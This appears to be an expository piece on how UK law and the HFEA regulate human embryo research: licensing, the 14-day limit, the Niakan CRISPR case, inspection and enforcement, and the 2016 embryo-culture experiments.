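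In England and Wales, nobody can bring a prosecution under the 1990 Act without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the public prosecution service. Northern Ireland has its own director, with the same power. The Act has no equivalent provision for Scotland, where public prosecutors already bring almost all criminal cases. English law generally allows private prosecutions, so without this requirement opponents of embryo research might have tried to prosecute scientists themselves. The HFEA also needs this consent, so it has to persuade an independent prosecutor that a case is worth bringing.

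### What can change without a new Act

The HFEA can tighten the rules for a single project by adding conditions to its licence, such as a shorter period of culture, but it cannot relax anything in the Act. Ministers can, if both Houses of Parliament approve, make regulations that add research purposes, extend the definition of an embryo to cover new inventions, or ban particular uses of embryos.

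Regulations can be passed quickly. On 16 August 2000, according to DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, an expert group under the Chief Medical Officer published the report that led to the 2001 regulations. The Commons approved the regulations on 19 December and the Lords on 22 January, and they came into force on 31 January. That took less than six months, compared with more than six years from the Warnock report to the 1990 Act. The 1990 Act allowed ministers to add purposes only for research on disease or on the creation and development of embryos. The 2008 Act dropped that restriction, so ministers could propose any purpose.

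Regulations can also loosen one of the absolute bans. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to treat an embryo as "permitted" after a procedure to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. The procedure had not yet been shown to work safely, and Parliament left ministers to decide when the science was ready. They used the power in 2015, which led to the births announced in 2025.

It made no such exception for the 14-day limit. Ministers can ban keeping an embryo in circumstances they specify, which seems wide enough to let them shorten the limit. They have a matching power over mixed human and animal embryos, and the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* give shortening the 14 days for those embryos as an example of its use. Nothing in the Act lets ministers lengthen the limit for either kind, so the committee of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists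 that had wanted ministers to be able to change the figure got only part of what it asked for. There is no obvious way round this, because ministers can add to the definition of an embryo but cannot remove anything from it, and their power to adjust other laws to fit a new definition does not extend to the 1990 Act itself.

A longer limit therefore needs a new Act, which takes much more work than regulations. MPs normally vote for or against regulations as they stand, usually after a short debate. A bill goes through several stages in each House, and members can try to amend it at most of them and can also raise related subjects. The 1990 Act contains a section that changed abortion law, so a government that wanted only to replace "14" with a larger number might have to debate abortion as well.

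This makes the limit politically stable but gives it no special legal protection, since a simple majority in Parliament could abolish it, as with any other British law. Scientists cannot get it extended by persuading the regulator or a minister, so people who accepted embryo research because of the limit have some assurance that it will not change without a public argument. But the law also responds slowly when there is a good case for change. In 2017 Montgomery thought Parliament unlikely to consider an extension without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case", in remarks that the Nuffield Foundation published. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in December 2026 that there was a strong case for a maximum of 30 days under strict conditions, but British laboratories must still stop at 14 unless Parliament passes a new Act.

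## How an application to use embryos is decided

Parliament settled which kinds of embryo research are legal, and the HFEA decides which projects go ahead. A new project needs approval from an ethics committee, opinions from outside scientists and a visit from inspectors before a committee of HFEA members votes on it. According to the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026), staff put forward only three new applications and 50 renewals in the year to March 2026, including those from fertility clinics.

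### Who sits on the HFEA

The health secretary appoints every member of the HFEA, for up to three years at a time. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, part of the 1990 Act, bars people from being chair or deputy chair if they are or have been a doctor, have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or have helped to commission or fund research on them. People from these groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members.

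The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority currently has a lay chair, a lay deputy chair and 12 other members. Five of those 12 are professionals, the most the law allows.

New or difficult licensing decisions go to the Licence Committee, which has up to seven members and meets six times a year. A lay majority is less certain here, because the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) require only three members for a meeting and don't set how many of them must be lay. A scientist can also chair the committee, although the law would bar that person from chairing the HFEA. The committee's current chair is a bishop, Graham James.

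Britain has so few licensed projects that an expert member may well know the applicant. Any member with a direct or indirect interest in a licence has to declare it and normally takes no further part. If that member takes part anyway, the decision has no legal effect.

### From first enquiry to inspection

A researcher first sends the HFEA an enquiry form. The HFEA then assigns an inspector to explain the requirements, according to the government guidance page *Human fertilisation and embryology licence*. The researcher must nominate a "person responsible", who supervises the project and is legally responsible for it. This person must complete an HFEA entry programme before the application is submitted.

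The HFEA's *General Directions 0008* (2024) list what an application must contain, including a floor plan of the laboratory, a self-assessment questionnaire, the consent forms, and all the information that donors will receive. The applicant must also show that a research ethics committee has approved the project. These committees are separate from the HFEA, and the National Health Service usually runs them. Among other things, they check whether donors will understand what they are agreeing to. If anything is missing from the application, the HFEA normally waits for it before processing the application.

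The HFEA charges £500 for a new or renewed research licence, or £750 if the project involves cloning or making stem cells from embryos (HFEA, *Licence fees*, 2024). In April 2026 it raised its charge to clinics to £115 for each IVF treatment but announced no change for research (HFEA, 2026). The £500 fee is less than the HFEA collects from five IVF treatments, and it has to cover an inspection, a scientific review and a committee's time. Most of the HFEA's income comes from clinics, so they are probably subsidising the regulation of research.

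Once the application is complete, the HFEA sends it to outside scientists for peer review. According to *HFEA License Applications* (Gardner, 2024), a guide for researchers at Imperial College London, the reviewers must determine whether the project falls within the law, whether it needs human embryos to achieve its aims, and whether it needs the number and type of embryos requested. Reviewers may also comment on whether the research is important or likely to work, though the required questions don't directly address this.

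Inspectors then visit the laboratory, usually for half a day to a day, and write a report with a recommendation. The applicant can normally comment on the report before the committee sees it.

### How the Licence Committee votes

The committee decides from written papers, which members usually receive a week before the meeting. The applicant does not attend. A legal adviser attends and the chair can also invite a scientific adviser, but neither has a vote. The HFEA gives members a decision tree, a flowchart of the questions they must answer, and expects them to take each question separately and in order.

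Some of the questions are administrative, such as whether the applicant has paid the fee and whether the application covers a single project. Others concern the premises and the person responsible, who must have suitable qualifications, experience and character. James warned in the HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025) that a rapid turnover of persons responsible can be a sign of trouble at a clinic, and that some clinics struggle to find anyone qualified. The committee must also apply the intended purpose test and the necessity test.

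Every member present must vote. The chair has no casting vote, and if the vote is tied, the applicant does not get a licence. The committee must record the reasons for its decision in the minutes, including why it thinks the project needs embryos, and the HFEA publishes the minutes. This makes it harder for the committee to approve a project simply because the applicant is eminent.

If the committee grants a licence, it also decides how long the licence will last, up to three years, and whether to add conditions to the standard ones that apply to every laboratory. Under the HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022), for example, scientists may carry out only the activities that the licence names. The committee must explain why any condition it adds is a proportionate response to a particular concern. According to Gardner, a team whose licence lasts more than a year must send the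 HFEA an annual progress report.

Renewals have to pass the same tests as new applications. The project must still need human embryos, so a team could lose its licence if a good substitute had appeared. But the Licence Committee may never see the application, because a panel of three HFEA employees can renew a research licence if the application raises nothing complex or controversial. When staff are unsure whether the panel or the committee should handle a matter, the HFEA tells them to presume it belongs with the panel. This saves time, but it relies on somebody noticing when a seemingly routine renewal contains something new.

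The HFEA aims to process most applications within four months. In 2025–26 it took an average of 60 working days after an inspection to tell the applicant the result, against a target of no more than 80. That average also covers clinics, so research applications may take more or less time. An applicant who just misses a committee meeting could wait about two months for the next one.

### The Crick Institute's request to edit embryos

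On 14 January 2016, a renewal that did contain something new reached the committee. It was for project R0162, which had held a licence since 2005. The person responsible was Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London. Her team studied how the cells of an early embryo come to form either the body or the placenta, and how to grow better stem cells from embryos. The embryos came from patients at two fertility clinics.

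Niakan wanted to add a technique called CRISPR/Cas9, which cuts DNA at a chosen point. The cell often damages the gene while repairing the cut, so scientists can use the technique to disable a gene and learn what it does from what goes wrong. She planned to practise on stem cells before moving to embryos, starting with a gene called OCT4. BioNews' *HFEA grants permission to genetically edit human embryos* reported that her team would be the first outside China to edit human embryos.

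*Licence Committee* (2016), the HFEA's published minutes, comes with the inspectors' report, and together they record the application and the committee's reasoning in unusual detail. The four members present were Andy Greenfield, a geneticist, who chaired the meeting; his deputy, Lee Rayfield, a bishop; Kate Brian; and Anita Bharucha. None declared a conflict of interest.

#### The reviewers' doubts

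The HFEA had sent the application to two scientists for review. One could not support the research, doubting that Niakan could get enough normal embryos at the right stage, since the editing would probably need newly fertilised eggs or embryos of only a few cells. The other asked whether the experiments would use as few embryos as possible, why so few had survived freezing and thawing, and whether the team had enough experience with the technique.

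The project's figures gave some reason for concern. Over the three years of the previous licence, the team had received 736 embryos and thawed 367, of which only 118 were good enough to use.

Niakan replied to both reviewers in writing. The reviewer who had refused to support the work amended one part of the review after reading her reply, and Niakan responded to the change. On the day of the meeting, members accepted papers that included emails from her dated the day before. HFEA staff thought she had broadly answered the concerns. The minutes do not record whether the doubtful reviewer came to support the project, and the committee did not treat that support as essential.

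#### Another technique, or another species

One reviewer suggested RNA interference, which reduces a gene's effect without altering the gene. The committee preferred CRISPR because other studies had found it efficient and precise, and thought it more likely to succeed. It also took the suggestion as a sign that the reviewer accepted the general idea of studying genes by disabling them in human embryos. The choice was less stark than it seems from the minutes, because Niakan's plan included RNA interference as a parallel method.

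The committee then had to decide whether the work needed human embryos. It found that some of the gene products Niakan wanted to study are absent from mouse embryos at the same stage, and that human embryos develop differently from those of other animals in several respects. Stem cells could not fully replace embryos either. Niakan's team had earlier compared gene activity in human and mouse embryos and found genes active in one species but not the other. It had also found that human stem cells differ from the embryonic cells they are supposed to resemble. The licensed project had therefore produced much of the evidence for its own renewal, which isn't improper but explains why the committee needed outside reviewers to check the argument.

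Niakan had estimated how many embryos she would need at each stage of the research and promised to move to the next stage only if the results so far justified it, which reassured the committee. It accepted that the project might help with three of the permitted purposes: treating serious disease, understanding how embryos develop, and treating infertility, which was a new purpose for this licence. The committee acknowledged that patients might benefit only "in the long term".

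#### The missing ethics approval

The application lacked a required document showing ethics approval for the gene editing. A research ethics committee had approved only the existing project. When Niakan's team asked it to consider the new work, the ethics committee advised the team to wait until the HFEA had granted a licence, but the HFEA wanted to see ethics approval first. After several discussions the ethics committee agreed to accept an application. It received this on 11 December 2015 and promised to consider it within 35 days, a deadline that fell the day after the Licence Committee met.

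The legal adviser told members that they could postpone the decision or grant the licence with a condition. They renewed the licence for three years, on condition that none of the new work began until an ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA's staff had acknowledged evidence of the approval. The members also asked to see the project's annual reports and decided to handle any later application or renewal themselves, so the staff panel could not deal with the project alone.

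Greenfield signed the minutes on 28 January, 100 days after the inspection. Niakan's team published its main result in *Nature* in 2017. Human embryos in which the team had disabled the gene OCT4 mostly failed to form a proper blastocyst, and the loss affected both the cells that would have formed the placenta and those that would have formed the body. Mouse embryos without the gene can still form a blastocyst. The team ended the experiments after about seven days, half the time the law allowed. In 2021 it reported that the editing had sometimes removed or disrupted large stretches of the chromosome around the target.

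The difference between the species supports the committee's view that studying mice would not have been enough. The team also evidently found enough embryos for the experiment, despite the reviewer's doubts.

### What the committee left to others

The committee treated the shortage of suitable embryos as a question of feasibility, which it decided should not affect whether it renewed the licence. There are good reasons to leave feasibility out of the decision. Scientists and their funders already judge whether an experiment is likely to work, and they lose time and money if they are wrong. A regulator that refused every uncertain project would also block a lot of worthwhile research, especially when a technique was new.

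But feasibility is hard to separate from necessity. If a team cannot get enough embryos to answer its question, it may use up the ones it has and learn nothing, and it is hard to see how that use was necessary. The committee did not consistently separate the two, since it considered the chance of success when it compared CRISPR with RNA interference. Niakan's step-by-step plan reduced this problem because it gave her a reason to stop early if the first experiments failed. The committee would have had much less reason to set feasibility aside if a team had proposed to use all its embryos in one large experiment.

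The minutes contain no discussion of whether it is right to edit the genes of human embryos. Parliament had dropped its ban in 2008, and the committee's job was to apply the law to one project. Members did confirm that nobody would transfer an edited embryo to a woman or keep one beyond the legal limit, and they left the ethics committee to consider whether the donors' consent covered gene editing. Four people at a private meeting would have had little authority to reopen a question that Parliament had settled, though this would disappoint anyone who hoped the HFEA would hold a moral debate about each new technique.

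The case is also some evidence against the complaint in *The "special status" of the human embryo in the United Kingdom* that this status has no visible effect on official decisions. Niakan had to explain why she could not use mice and how many embryos each step would take. The inspectors checked that her team labelled every embryo individually, and noted that an incubator in a shared room had no lock. She agreed not to use the incubator until it had one. A biologist working with skin cells would not be asked to do all this. Still, these rules limit how scientists use embryos and how many they use, which will not satisfy someone who thinks an embryo has the rights of a person.

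### Refusal and appeal

If the Licence Committee intends to refuse an application, it must first send the applicant a notice with its reasons. The applicant then has 28 days to ask to respond, either in writing or at a hearing. A different committee of seven independent members, none of whom sits on the HFEA, considers the response. An applicant who loses there can go to a separate Appeals Committee, which also has seven independent members and is the last stage of the HFEA's own process.

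An applicant has the burden of showing why the HFEA should not refuse a licence, but if the HFEA wants to take away an existing licence, its inspector has to make the case. Together with the rule on tied votes, this means that if the arguments are evenly balanced, a new project does not go ahead, while an existing one continues until its licence expires.

The HFEA's annual totals count applications that reached a decision-maker. They do not separate research from clinics or show how many applicants failed, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from them. Even an exact rate would be hard to interpret, because a researcher with a weak case has several chances to improve it or give up without a formal refusal. An inspector advises researchers before they apply, and applicants can answer reviewers' criticism before the vote. Few refusals could mean that the HFEA is lenient, or that its requirements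 discourage bad applications. Determining which would require knowing how many researchers enquired but never applied, and how much the others changed their plans.

### Complaints about cost and delay

Researchers have complained about the system at least since the mid-2000s, when the HFEA proposed raising the fee for a research licence from £200 to £6,000 to comply with a government rule that regulated organisations should pay the full cost of regulation. In The Scientist's *UK stem cell research at risk*, researchers objected that this would stifle new fields, and pointed out that local ethics committees approved their projects before the HFEA saw them. According to BioNews, Alison Murdoch, who led IVF research at Newcastle, said that IVF units paid for much of their basic research themselves and that £6,000 might use up all the money for a small project. The HFEA backed down, and BioNews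 later reported a new proposal for fees of £500 and £750, the same amounts as in the 2024 table.

The complaint about duplication has some merit, because an ethics committee, the reviewers, the inspectors and the Licence Committee all examine the same project and some of their questions overlap. In Niakan's case, the ethics committee and the HFEA each wanted the other to go first. The HFEA's condition got round this without weakening either check, since the team still needed both approvals before it could edit an embryo. An agreed order would have spared the team the earlier negotiations. Gardner tells researchers at Imperial to get ethics approval before they apply to the HFEA, which settles the order as long as the ethics committee agrees to go first.

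Delays can be longer when the regulator is unsure whether to allow a whole type of research. In January 2008 the Licence Committee gave King's College London and Newcastle University permission to create embryos that combined human and animal material. The HFEA had by then spent about 12 months considering the issue, according to BioNews' *HFEA authorises research using human-animal hybrid embryos*, and each licence lasted only one year. Parliament had not yet passed the 2008 Act, so the HFEA had little legal guidance in deciding its position. Later that year, shortly before the final Commons debate on the bill, BioNews published a comment piece titled *Strict research licence requirements are too prohibitive*.

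Niakan's request was just as novel scientifically, but it was decided far more quickly. By 2016 the law clearly allowed the HFEA to license gene editing in embryos, so the committee only had to judge whether her project met the tests.

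## How laboratories are inspected and breaches are handled

The HFEA sees very little of a licensed laboratory's work directly. The 1990 Act requires it to inspect the premises at least once every two years, and an inspector who visits for a day cannot watch an experiment that lasts a week or more. Inspectors therefore rely mostly on the laboratory's records, which they can compare with one another and with those of the clinic that supplied the embryos.

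### What the licence requires

Every research laboratory works under the HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022). HFEA staff who show identification may enter at any reasonable time, examine equipment and records, and watch any work in progress (condition R2). If the HFEA asks in writing for information to support an inspection, the laboratory has 28 days to send it (R3). A team that wants to carry out an activity its licence does not name must tell the HFEA and wait for an amended licence (R5).

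The HFEA decides what the laboratory must record and in what form, and it can demand copies (R13 to R15). It also sets a period during which nobody may remove information from the records (R16), so deleting an entry during that period is itself a breach.

Each embryo must also have a unique label (condition R26). A team may use an embryo only for the project it obtained the embryo for (R23), even if the same scientists run another licensed project. The laboratory must keep clinical and research roles separate (R27), which makes it harder for a doctor to divert a good embryo from a patient to an experiment.

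The laboratory must have and follow written procedures that stop embryos developing past the 14-day limit (R28). Inspectors can find a breach of this condition before any embryo has passed the limit, because a laboratory without such procedures has already broken its licence. But the laboratory chooses the method. The condition does not require a camera over the incubator or an automatic alarm, so the only proof that a team stopped on time may be a log entry by one of its members.

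### One embryo from clinic to disposal

If a couple having IVF in 2026 donate a spare embryo to a project at another site, the embryo is recorded in two sets of files.

| Date | What happens | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The clinic creates the embryo | The date of creation, which starts the 14-day count |
| 6 March | The clinic freezes it | The date of freezing, which pauses the count |
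| 20 and 27 May | The partners consent, on different days, to its use in a named project | Both consent forms and the information the couple received |
| 15 June | The clinic sends it to the laboratory | The clinic's dispatch record, the laboratory's receipt and the embryo's label |
| 8 September | The laboratory thaws it | The date of thawing, which restarts the count |
| 15 September | The team ends the experiment and disposes of the embryo | The end of culture, one day before the deadline, and the disposal record |
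| January 2027 | The person responsible reports the year's totals | The annual return to the HFEA |

Before the couple consent, trained staff must tell them what the project is, how it is funded and that refusing will not affect their treatment. Someone not directly involved in the treatment must be available to discuss the donation. Either partner can withdraw consent until the team uses the embryo. If the project involves making stem cells, staff must also tell the couple that the cells may keep growing indefinitely and that a company may profit from them without paying the donors. The ten-year limit on storage runs from the later of the two consent dates.

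The legal deadline depends on dates from both organisations, because the laboratory knows when it thawed the embryo but relies on the clinic for the first five days of the count. If the clinic had created the embryo on 1 March but recorded the wrong date, the deadline would be 15 September, and a laboratory working to 16 September could break the law without knowing it. An inspector who read only the laboratory's files would not notice the error.

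After the experiment, the team must destroy the embryo. The law does not specify a method, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, but the HFEA asks for "appropriate sensitivity" in its code of practice. Any stem cells the team has made from the embryo survive its destruction, and the laboratory must deposit a sample of them in the UK Stem Cell Bank.

The annual return gives the number of embryos that each project created, used or disposed of. In a newsletter, the HFEA reminded laboratories that their figures for 2025 were due by 31 January 2026. Inspectors can use these totals to check for missing embryos, since every embryo that a laboratory received should have been used or disposed of, or should still be in storage. For example, Niakan's team received 736 embryos and thawed 367, so inspectors could expect to find the other 369 in storage, or a record of what had happened to them.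 Inspectors cannot tell from the totals how long an embryo spent in culture, because one kept for seven days and one kept for 17 each count as one embryo used.

### Where the embryos come from

A scientist who wanted to work in secret would first need embryos, almost all of which come from licensed fertility clinics. In a review of published British research, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found 121 studies that used donated embryos and only three that used embryos made for research. A team that wants to make embryos for research needs specific permission and has to show an exceptional need that surplus embryos cannot meet. It also needs eggs, which are hard to obtain outside a clinic.

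The supply of embryos for research is small. In late 2025 there were 18 licensed projects, and 12 clinics, about a tenth of Britain's fertility clinics, were recruiting donors for them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites an estimate that patients donated more than 108,000 embryos to research between 1990 and 2019. Donations peaked at about 17,000 in 2004 and had fallen 96% to 675 by 2019. The Council heard that one busy laboratory might use around 300 embryos a year, so the 2019 total would have supplied little more than two such laboratories. The number of published studies has nevertheless risen steadily, and the Council has not found a clear explanation.

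Part of the decline probably reflects a move from embryos to stem cells. The other suggested cause is the consent rule, which lets patients donate only to a specific, named project. If their clinic has no link to a project, it has nowhere to send their embryos. Even if it has a link, the project may need embryos of a different age or quality. *Modernising fertility law* (2023), the HFEA's proposals for changing the 1990 Act, observed that consent rates vary considerably between clinics and suggested that some may not be discussing research with patients fully. Approved projects can therefore run short of embryos while willing donors have theirs destroyed.

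The HFEA wants Parliament to allow research embryo banks. Patients at any clinic could donate to a bank, which would later pass the embryos to suitable projects. Donors could still choose a single project or rule out particular uses, such as making stem cells. The drawback is that many donors would be consenting to research that nobody had yet designed. Inspection need not become harder, because the HFEA would regulate the bank as well as each project, and inspectors could also compare the bank's records of embryos received and sent out with the laboratory's records.

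The HFEA oversees few enough projects that its staff can know each one, and anyone diverting embryos to an unlicensed experiment would have to take them from a small, counted stock. A regulator overseeing thousands of laboratories could not assume that the same methods would work as well.

### What an inspection can detect

Since the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors have examined documents remotely as well as visiting in person. The government's internal auditors gave this mixed approach their highest rating in 2022, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023). Some clinics complained that inspectors asked the same questions remotely and again on site. The HFEA loses between 5% and 10% of its inspectors each year, partly because private companies pay better.

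An active research centre can get more attention than the law requires. The HFEA's page for *The Francis Crick Institute* lists eight sets of minutes or reports from January 2016 to early September 2018, three of which include an inspection report.

Even frequent inspections are unlikely to catch a breach while it is happening. Suppose a team kept an embryo alive for three days past the limit, and inspectors visited on one random day in each two-year period. The chance that they would arrive during those three days is about 0.4%, and it would be lower if the team knew when they were coming.

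Inspectors have a better chance of finding a breach by checking records. If a laboratory used 300 embryos in a year and kept one past 14 days, inspectors who read 30 culture records at random would have a one in ten chance of picking that embryo's record. Reading all 300 would reveal the breach, but only if the team had written down the true dates. Inspectors would probably learn of a falsified log only if a colleague reported it. The HFEA does act on such reports. According to the minutes in HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026), it carried out 11 extra inspections in the year to March 2026 because of whistleblowing, complaints or its own concerns. The minutes don't say how many were at clinics and how many at research laboratories.

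In 2023 the HFEA asked for the freedom to decide how often to inspect, so that it could spend more time on centres with problems. The Progress Educational Trust (2023), a charity that promotes public understanding of fertility and genetics, thought researchers would benefit from the same flexibility. It was disappointed that the HFEA's consultation discussed inspection only for clinics, which it said gave the impression that research was "an afterthought". Fewer visits to a well-run laboratory would do little harm if inspectors still read its records, since visits rarely catch a breach as it happens.

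### From a warning to the loss of a licence

When inspectors find a problem at a research centre or clinic, they follow the HFEA's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy*. They give one score from 1 to 5 for how likely the problem is to happen or recur, and another for how much harm it has done or might do, then multiply the two. A problem that is likely to recur (4) and would cause moderate harm (3) scores 12. Inspectors can then raise or lower the score depending, for example, on whether the person responsible was honest and acted quickly.

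| Score | Usual response |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Tell the person responsible what to fix and by when |
| 5–9 | The same, with closer checks or shorter deadlines |
| 10–12 | Urgent action, which can include a warning letter, an extra inspection or a recommendation to add licence conditions |
| 15–16 | Similar measures, taken immediately |
| 20–25 | Recommend refusing, suspending or revoking the licence, after a review by senior managers |

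The policy's examples of harm come from fertility treatment, such as giving a patient the wrong date for egg collection or losing embryos when a storage tank fails. Keeping a research embryo to day 15 is hard to rate on this scale because it harms no patient. Inspectors would probably treat it as a threat to public confidence, which the policy also counts as a risk.

They would also have grounds to suspect a crime, for which the policy has a separate procedure. The inspector consults the director of compliance, who may recommend calling the police or asking a magistrate for a search warrant. The HFEA's chief executive decides in consultation with its chair. A conviction for breaking the 14-day limit can bring a prison sentence, a much more serious penalty than the HFEA's own sanctions.

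Inspectors can send a warning letter themselves, but only a licensing committee can add conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. The committee can also postpone a decision to ask for more information. In May 2026 every item before the Licence Committee concerned research, and the committee had previously postponed two of them for that reason.

The HFEA has complained for years that its formal powers are too severe to be useful. According to its discussion paper *Regulatory reform* (2022), a committee can suspend a licence or impose new conditions only if it has grounds to revoke the licence, or suspects that it has. A suspension takes effect at once, but if a clinic contests any other sanction, the HFEA usually has to wait until the process is over, which can take many months. In 2023 its chair, Julia Chain, called the powers "too slow and blunt" in the HFEA's *Fertility law needs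 modernising says UK regulator*.

The HFEA wants lower thresholds for suspensions and conditions, along with the power to issue formal written warnings and fines, but the government left these reforms out of the King's Speech, its programme of new laws, in May 2026. The HFEA still could not impose fines the following month, according to a briefing for a *House of Lords debate* (2026). It has made more use of publicity. The HFEA told clinics that, under a decision of September 2024, it issues a news release whenever its Licence Committee suspends a clinic's licence, revokes it or adds conditions to it.

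Persuasion can sometimes achieve more than formal powers. The Department of Health's *Triennial Review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2017) says the HFEA dropped a licence condition meant to reduce the number of twins and triplets born after IVF, partly to avoid the cost of a legal challenge. The HFEA continued to press clinics to transfer one embryo at a time. Multiple births fell from 23% of IVF births in 2007 to 5% in 2021.

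These complaints are about clinics and apply less strongly to research. The HFEA is reluctant to close a clinic because doing so interrupts patients' treatment. Suspending a research project mostly delays an experiment, and frozen embryos can stay in storage until it resumes. The threat of suspension is therefore more believable for a laboratory, although suspension would still be far too severe for a minor breach such as one unlabelled dish.

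### How much the clean record proves

There is no well-known case of a British laboratory breaking the 14-day limit. The government reviewed the HFEA in 2017 and 2023, and neither review mentions a breach in its passage on embryo research. Smaller failings, such as a missing label or an incomplete consent form, would appear in the inspection reports that the HFEA publishes for each centre, but those passages don't total them. The lack of reported breaches is therefore good evidence that there have been no serious scandals, but much weaker evidence that laboratories follow the rules day to day.

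The HFEA's oversight of fertility clinics shows how much it can miss. When an unmarried couple has treatment with donated eggs or sperm, the clinic must get the right consents beforehand to establish who the child's legal parents will be. Many clinics failed to do this for a small number of patients. The errors came to light through inspections and a 2013 request that every clinic audit its own records. According to the Department of Health, an HFEA audit found about 80 cases of concern. Some families had to go to court to settle who was legally a parent. The HFEA accepted that it could have been firmer in making clinics put things right quickly.

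The evidence in those cases was a form in a patient's file. Inspectors check such forms, yet routine inspections had still not been enough. An experiment that ran a few days too long would leave less evidence. But a research laboratory has far fewer files than a busy clinic, so inspectors could realistically read all of them.

The small number of projects also limits what a clean record can prove. Suppose Britain had 18 projects running throughout the past ten years, or 180 project-years, with an average of one breach per 60 project-years. Even if the HFEA detected every breach, there would be about a one in twenty chance of it finding none. If it detected only a tenth of them, a clean record would be equally likely with one breach per six project-years, or three a year across the country.

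Given those figures, the absence of known breaches proves little by itself, but there are other reasons to think the true number is very low. A scientist who learned something from a 16-day embryo could not publish it without confessing to a crime, and an unpublished discovery does little for a career. Several colleagues would usually know about the experiment, and any of them could report it. Many projects, like Niakan's, have no reason to approach the limit.

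For the law's first 25 years, nobody could keep a human embryo alive long enough to break the limit, so compliance in that period provides almost no evidence of whether scientists would have stopped at 14 days if they had been able to continue. The rule has been tested only since 2016, and only for the few teams able to keep embryos alive that long.

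## What happened when embryo culture reached the limit

When Parliament passed the 1990 Act, a human embryo in a dish rarely survived for more than a week. Nobody knew how to replace what the uterus provides after that. Some researchers grew embryos on cells from the lining of the uterus, but it was unclear whether these embryos took the right shape, according to the review *Mechanisms of human embryo development*. One team kept embryos growing for nine days, which remained the record until 2016.

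### A method that came from mice

The technique that broke the record began as a way to study mouse embryos. Morris (2017), who had belonged to the Cambridge group that developed it under Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, recounts its history in *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days*. In 2012 the group wanted to watch how a mouse embryo forms its head end, which happens out of sight during implantation. They grew the embryos in serum from human umbilical cords, on a soft gel coated with collagen. About 80% of the embryos stuck to the gel, and around half of those developed much as they would have in the uterus. By 2014 the group had replaced the gel with plastic, and the serum, which varied from batch to batch, with a commercial substitute.

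The group then tried culturing human embryos. It also taught the procedure to Alessia Deglincerti at Rockefeller University in New York, so that a second laboratory could check whether it worked. Both groups published their results on 4 May 2016.

Shahbazi, Jedrusik and colleagues (2016), in *Self-organisation of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues*, describe the Cambridge experiments. The team thawed embryos that IVF patients had donated, removed the outer shell of each one and placed it on a plastic dish. By the end of day 7 the embryo, a hollow ball of cells, had collapsed and attached to the dish, where it grew until day 12 or 13. The team followed only five embryos that far, and three developed correctly. It examined a larger set of 59 at various ages up to day 11. Of these, 29 had kept the cells that would form the body, and in nine of the 29 those cells had arranged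 themselves around a cavity, as they do in a natural embryo.

IVF clinics increasingly keep embryos in 5% oxygen, which helps them survive the first week. When the Cambridge team kept older embryos at that level, all 20 lost the cells that would have formed the body, so the team used 21% oxygen, about the level in ordinary air.

A New York team thawed 91 embryos for *Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo* (Deglincerti, Croft and colleagues, 2016). Of these, 64 attached to the dish and 26 grew to a normal size and shape. On day 12 the team examined two embryos, which still had most features of natural ones, although their internal cavities seemed to have collapsed. By day 14 the eight embryos it examined had spread into growths that the team could not match to any natural stage, and it suspected that the flat dish was the cause.

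### Day 12, day 13 or day 14

Later accounts disagree about how far the two groups got. Morris put "14 days" in her title but wrote that both had stopped sooner. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics gives 12 to 13 days. In *The missing four weeks*, an article for the Francis Crick Institute's magazine, Scowcroft (2026) reports that nobody has passed day 13. Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development* gives day 14 for the university's own team.

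According to the original papers, the Cambridge group stopped on day 13 and the Rockefeller group continued until day 14, though the Rockefeller embryos resembled natural ones only until about day 12.

The Cambridge group stopped on day 13 by embryologists' count, which is usually day 14 under British law, so it probably used the whole period that Parliament allows. The Rockefeller group stopped a day later, on what would have been day 15 under British law, so the same experiment in Cambridge would probably have been a crime.

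### Embryos in a gel, and embryos of monkeys

Xiang, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *A developmental landscape of 3D-cultured human pre-gastrulation embryos*, avoided the problem of the flat dish by growing human embryos in three dimensions. *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems*, a review from January 2026, gives the details. The team kept each embryo in its own small well, in a fluid adjusted to resemble those of the fallopian tube and uterus. The fluid also contained a drug that stops stressed cells from dying. On day 9 the team embedded each embryo in a weak protein gel. The changes to the fluid raised the survival rate, but only to 23.4%.

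The surviving embryos kept their shape much better than those in flat dishes. They formed a disc with a front and a back end, and the most advanced had the rudiment of a primitive streak. A British team with the same result might have had to argue in court whether a rudiment counts as "the appearance of the primitive streak".

The 14-day limit does not apply to monkey embryos. In 2019 researchers in China kept cynomolgus monkey embryos alive until about day 20, past early gastrulation. Ma, Wang and colleagues discussed the work in *Comments on 'In vitro culture of cynomolgus monkey embryos beyond early gastrulation'* (2019). In 2023 two teams reached about day 25, when organs begin to form, and one saw the neural tube develop. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics puts the longest monkey culture at about 27 days. It adds that the methods are still inefficient and hard to reproduce, partly because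 both the embryo and its supporting tissues have to grow properly.

These experiments are the best available evidence of what might happen to a human embryo after day 14. *Pluripotent stem cells for the study of early human embryology* points out that the same two nutrient fluids support mouse, monkey and human embryos. Some human embryos might well have survived into a third week, then, if researchers had let them. But monkey embryos implant differently from human ones, and nobody can be sure that the methods would carry over to human embryos.

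Since then, researchers have concentrated on making human embryos develop more normally in the laboratory. Some teams add cells from the lining of the uterus, and others build small three-dimensional models of the lining for the embryo to implant in. Scowcroft reported in March 2026 that laboratory embryos still begin to differ from natural ones after the first week, which makes the results hard to trust. In December the Nuffield Council on Bioethics described research beyond day 14 as increasingly feasible.

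### What stopped the two groups in 2016

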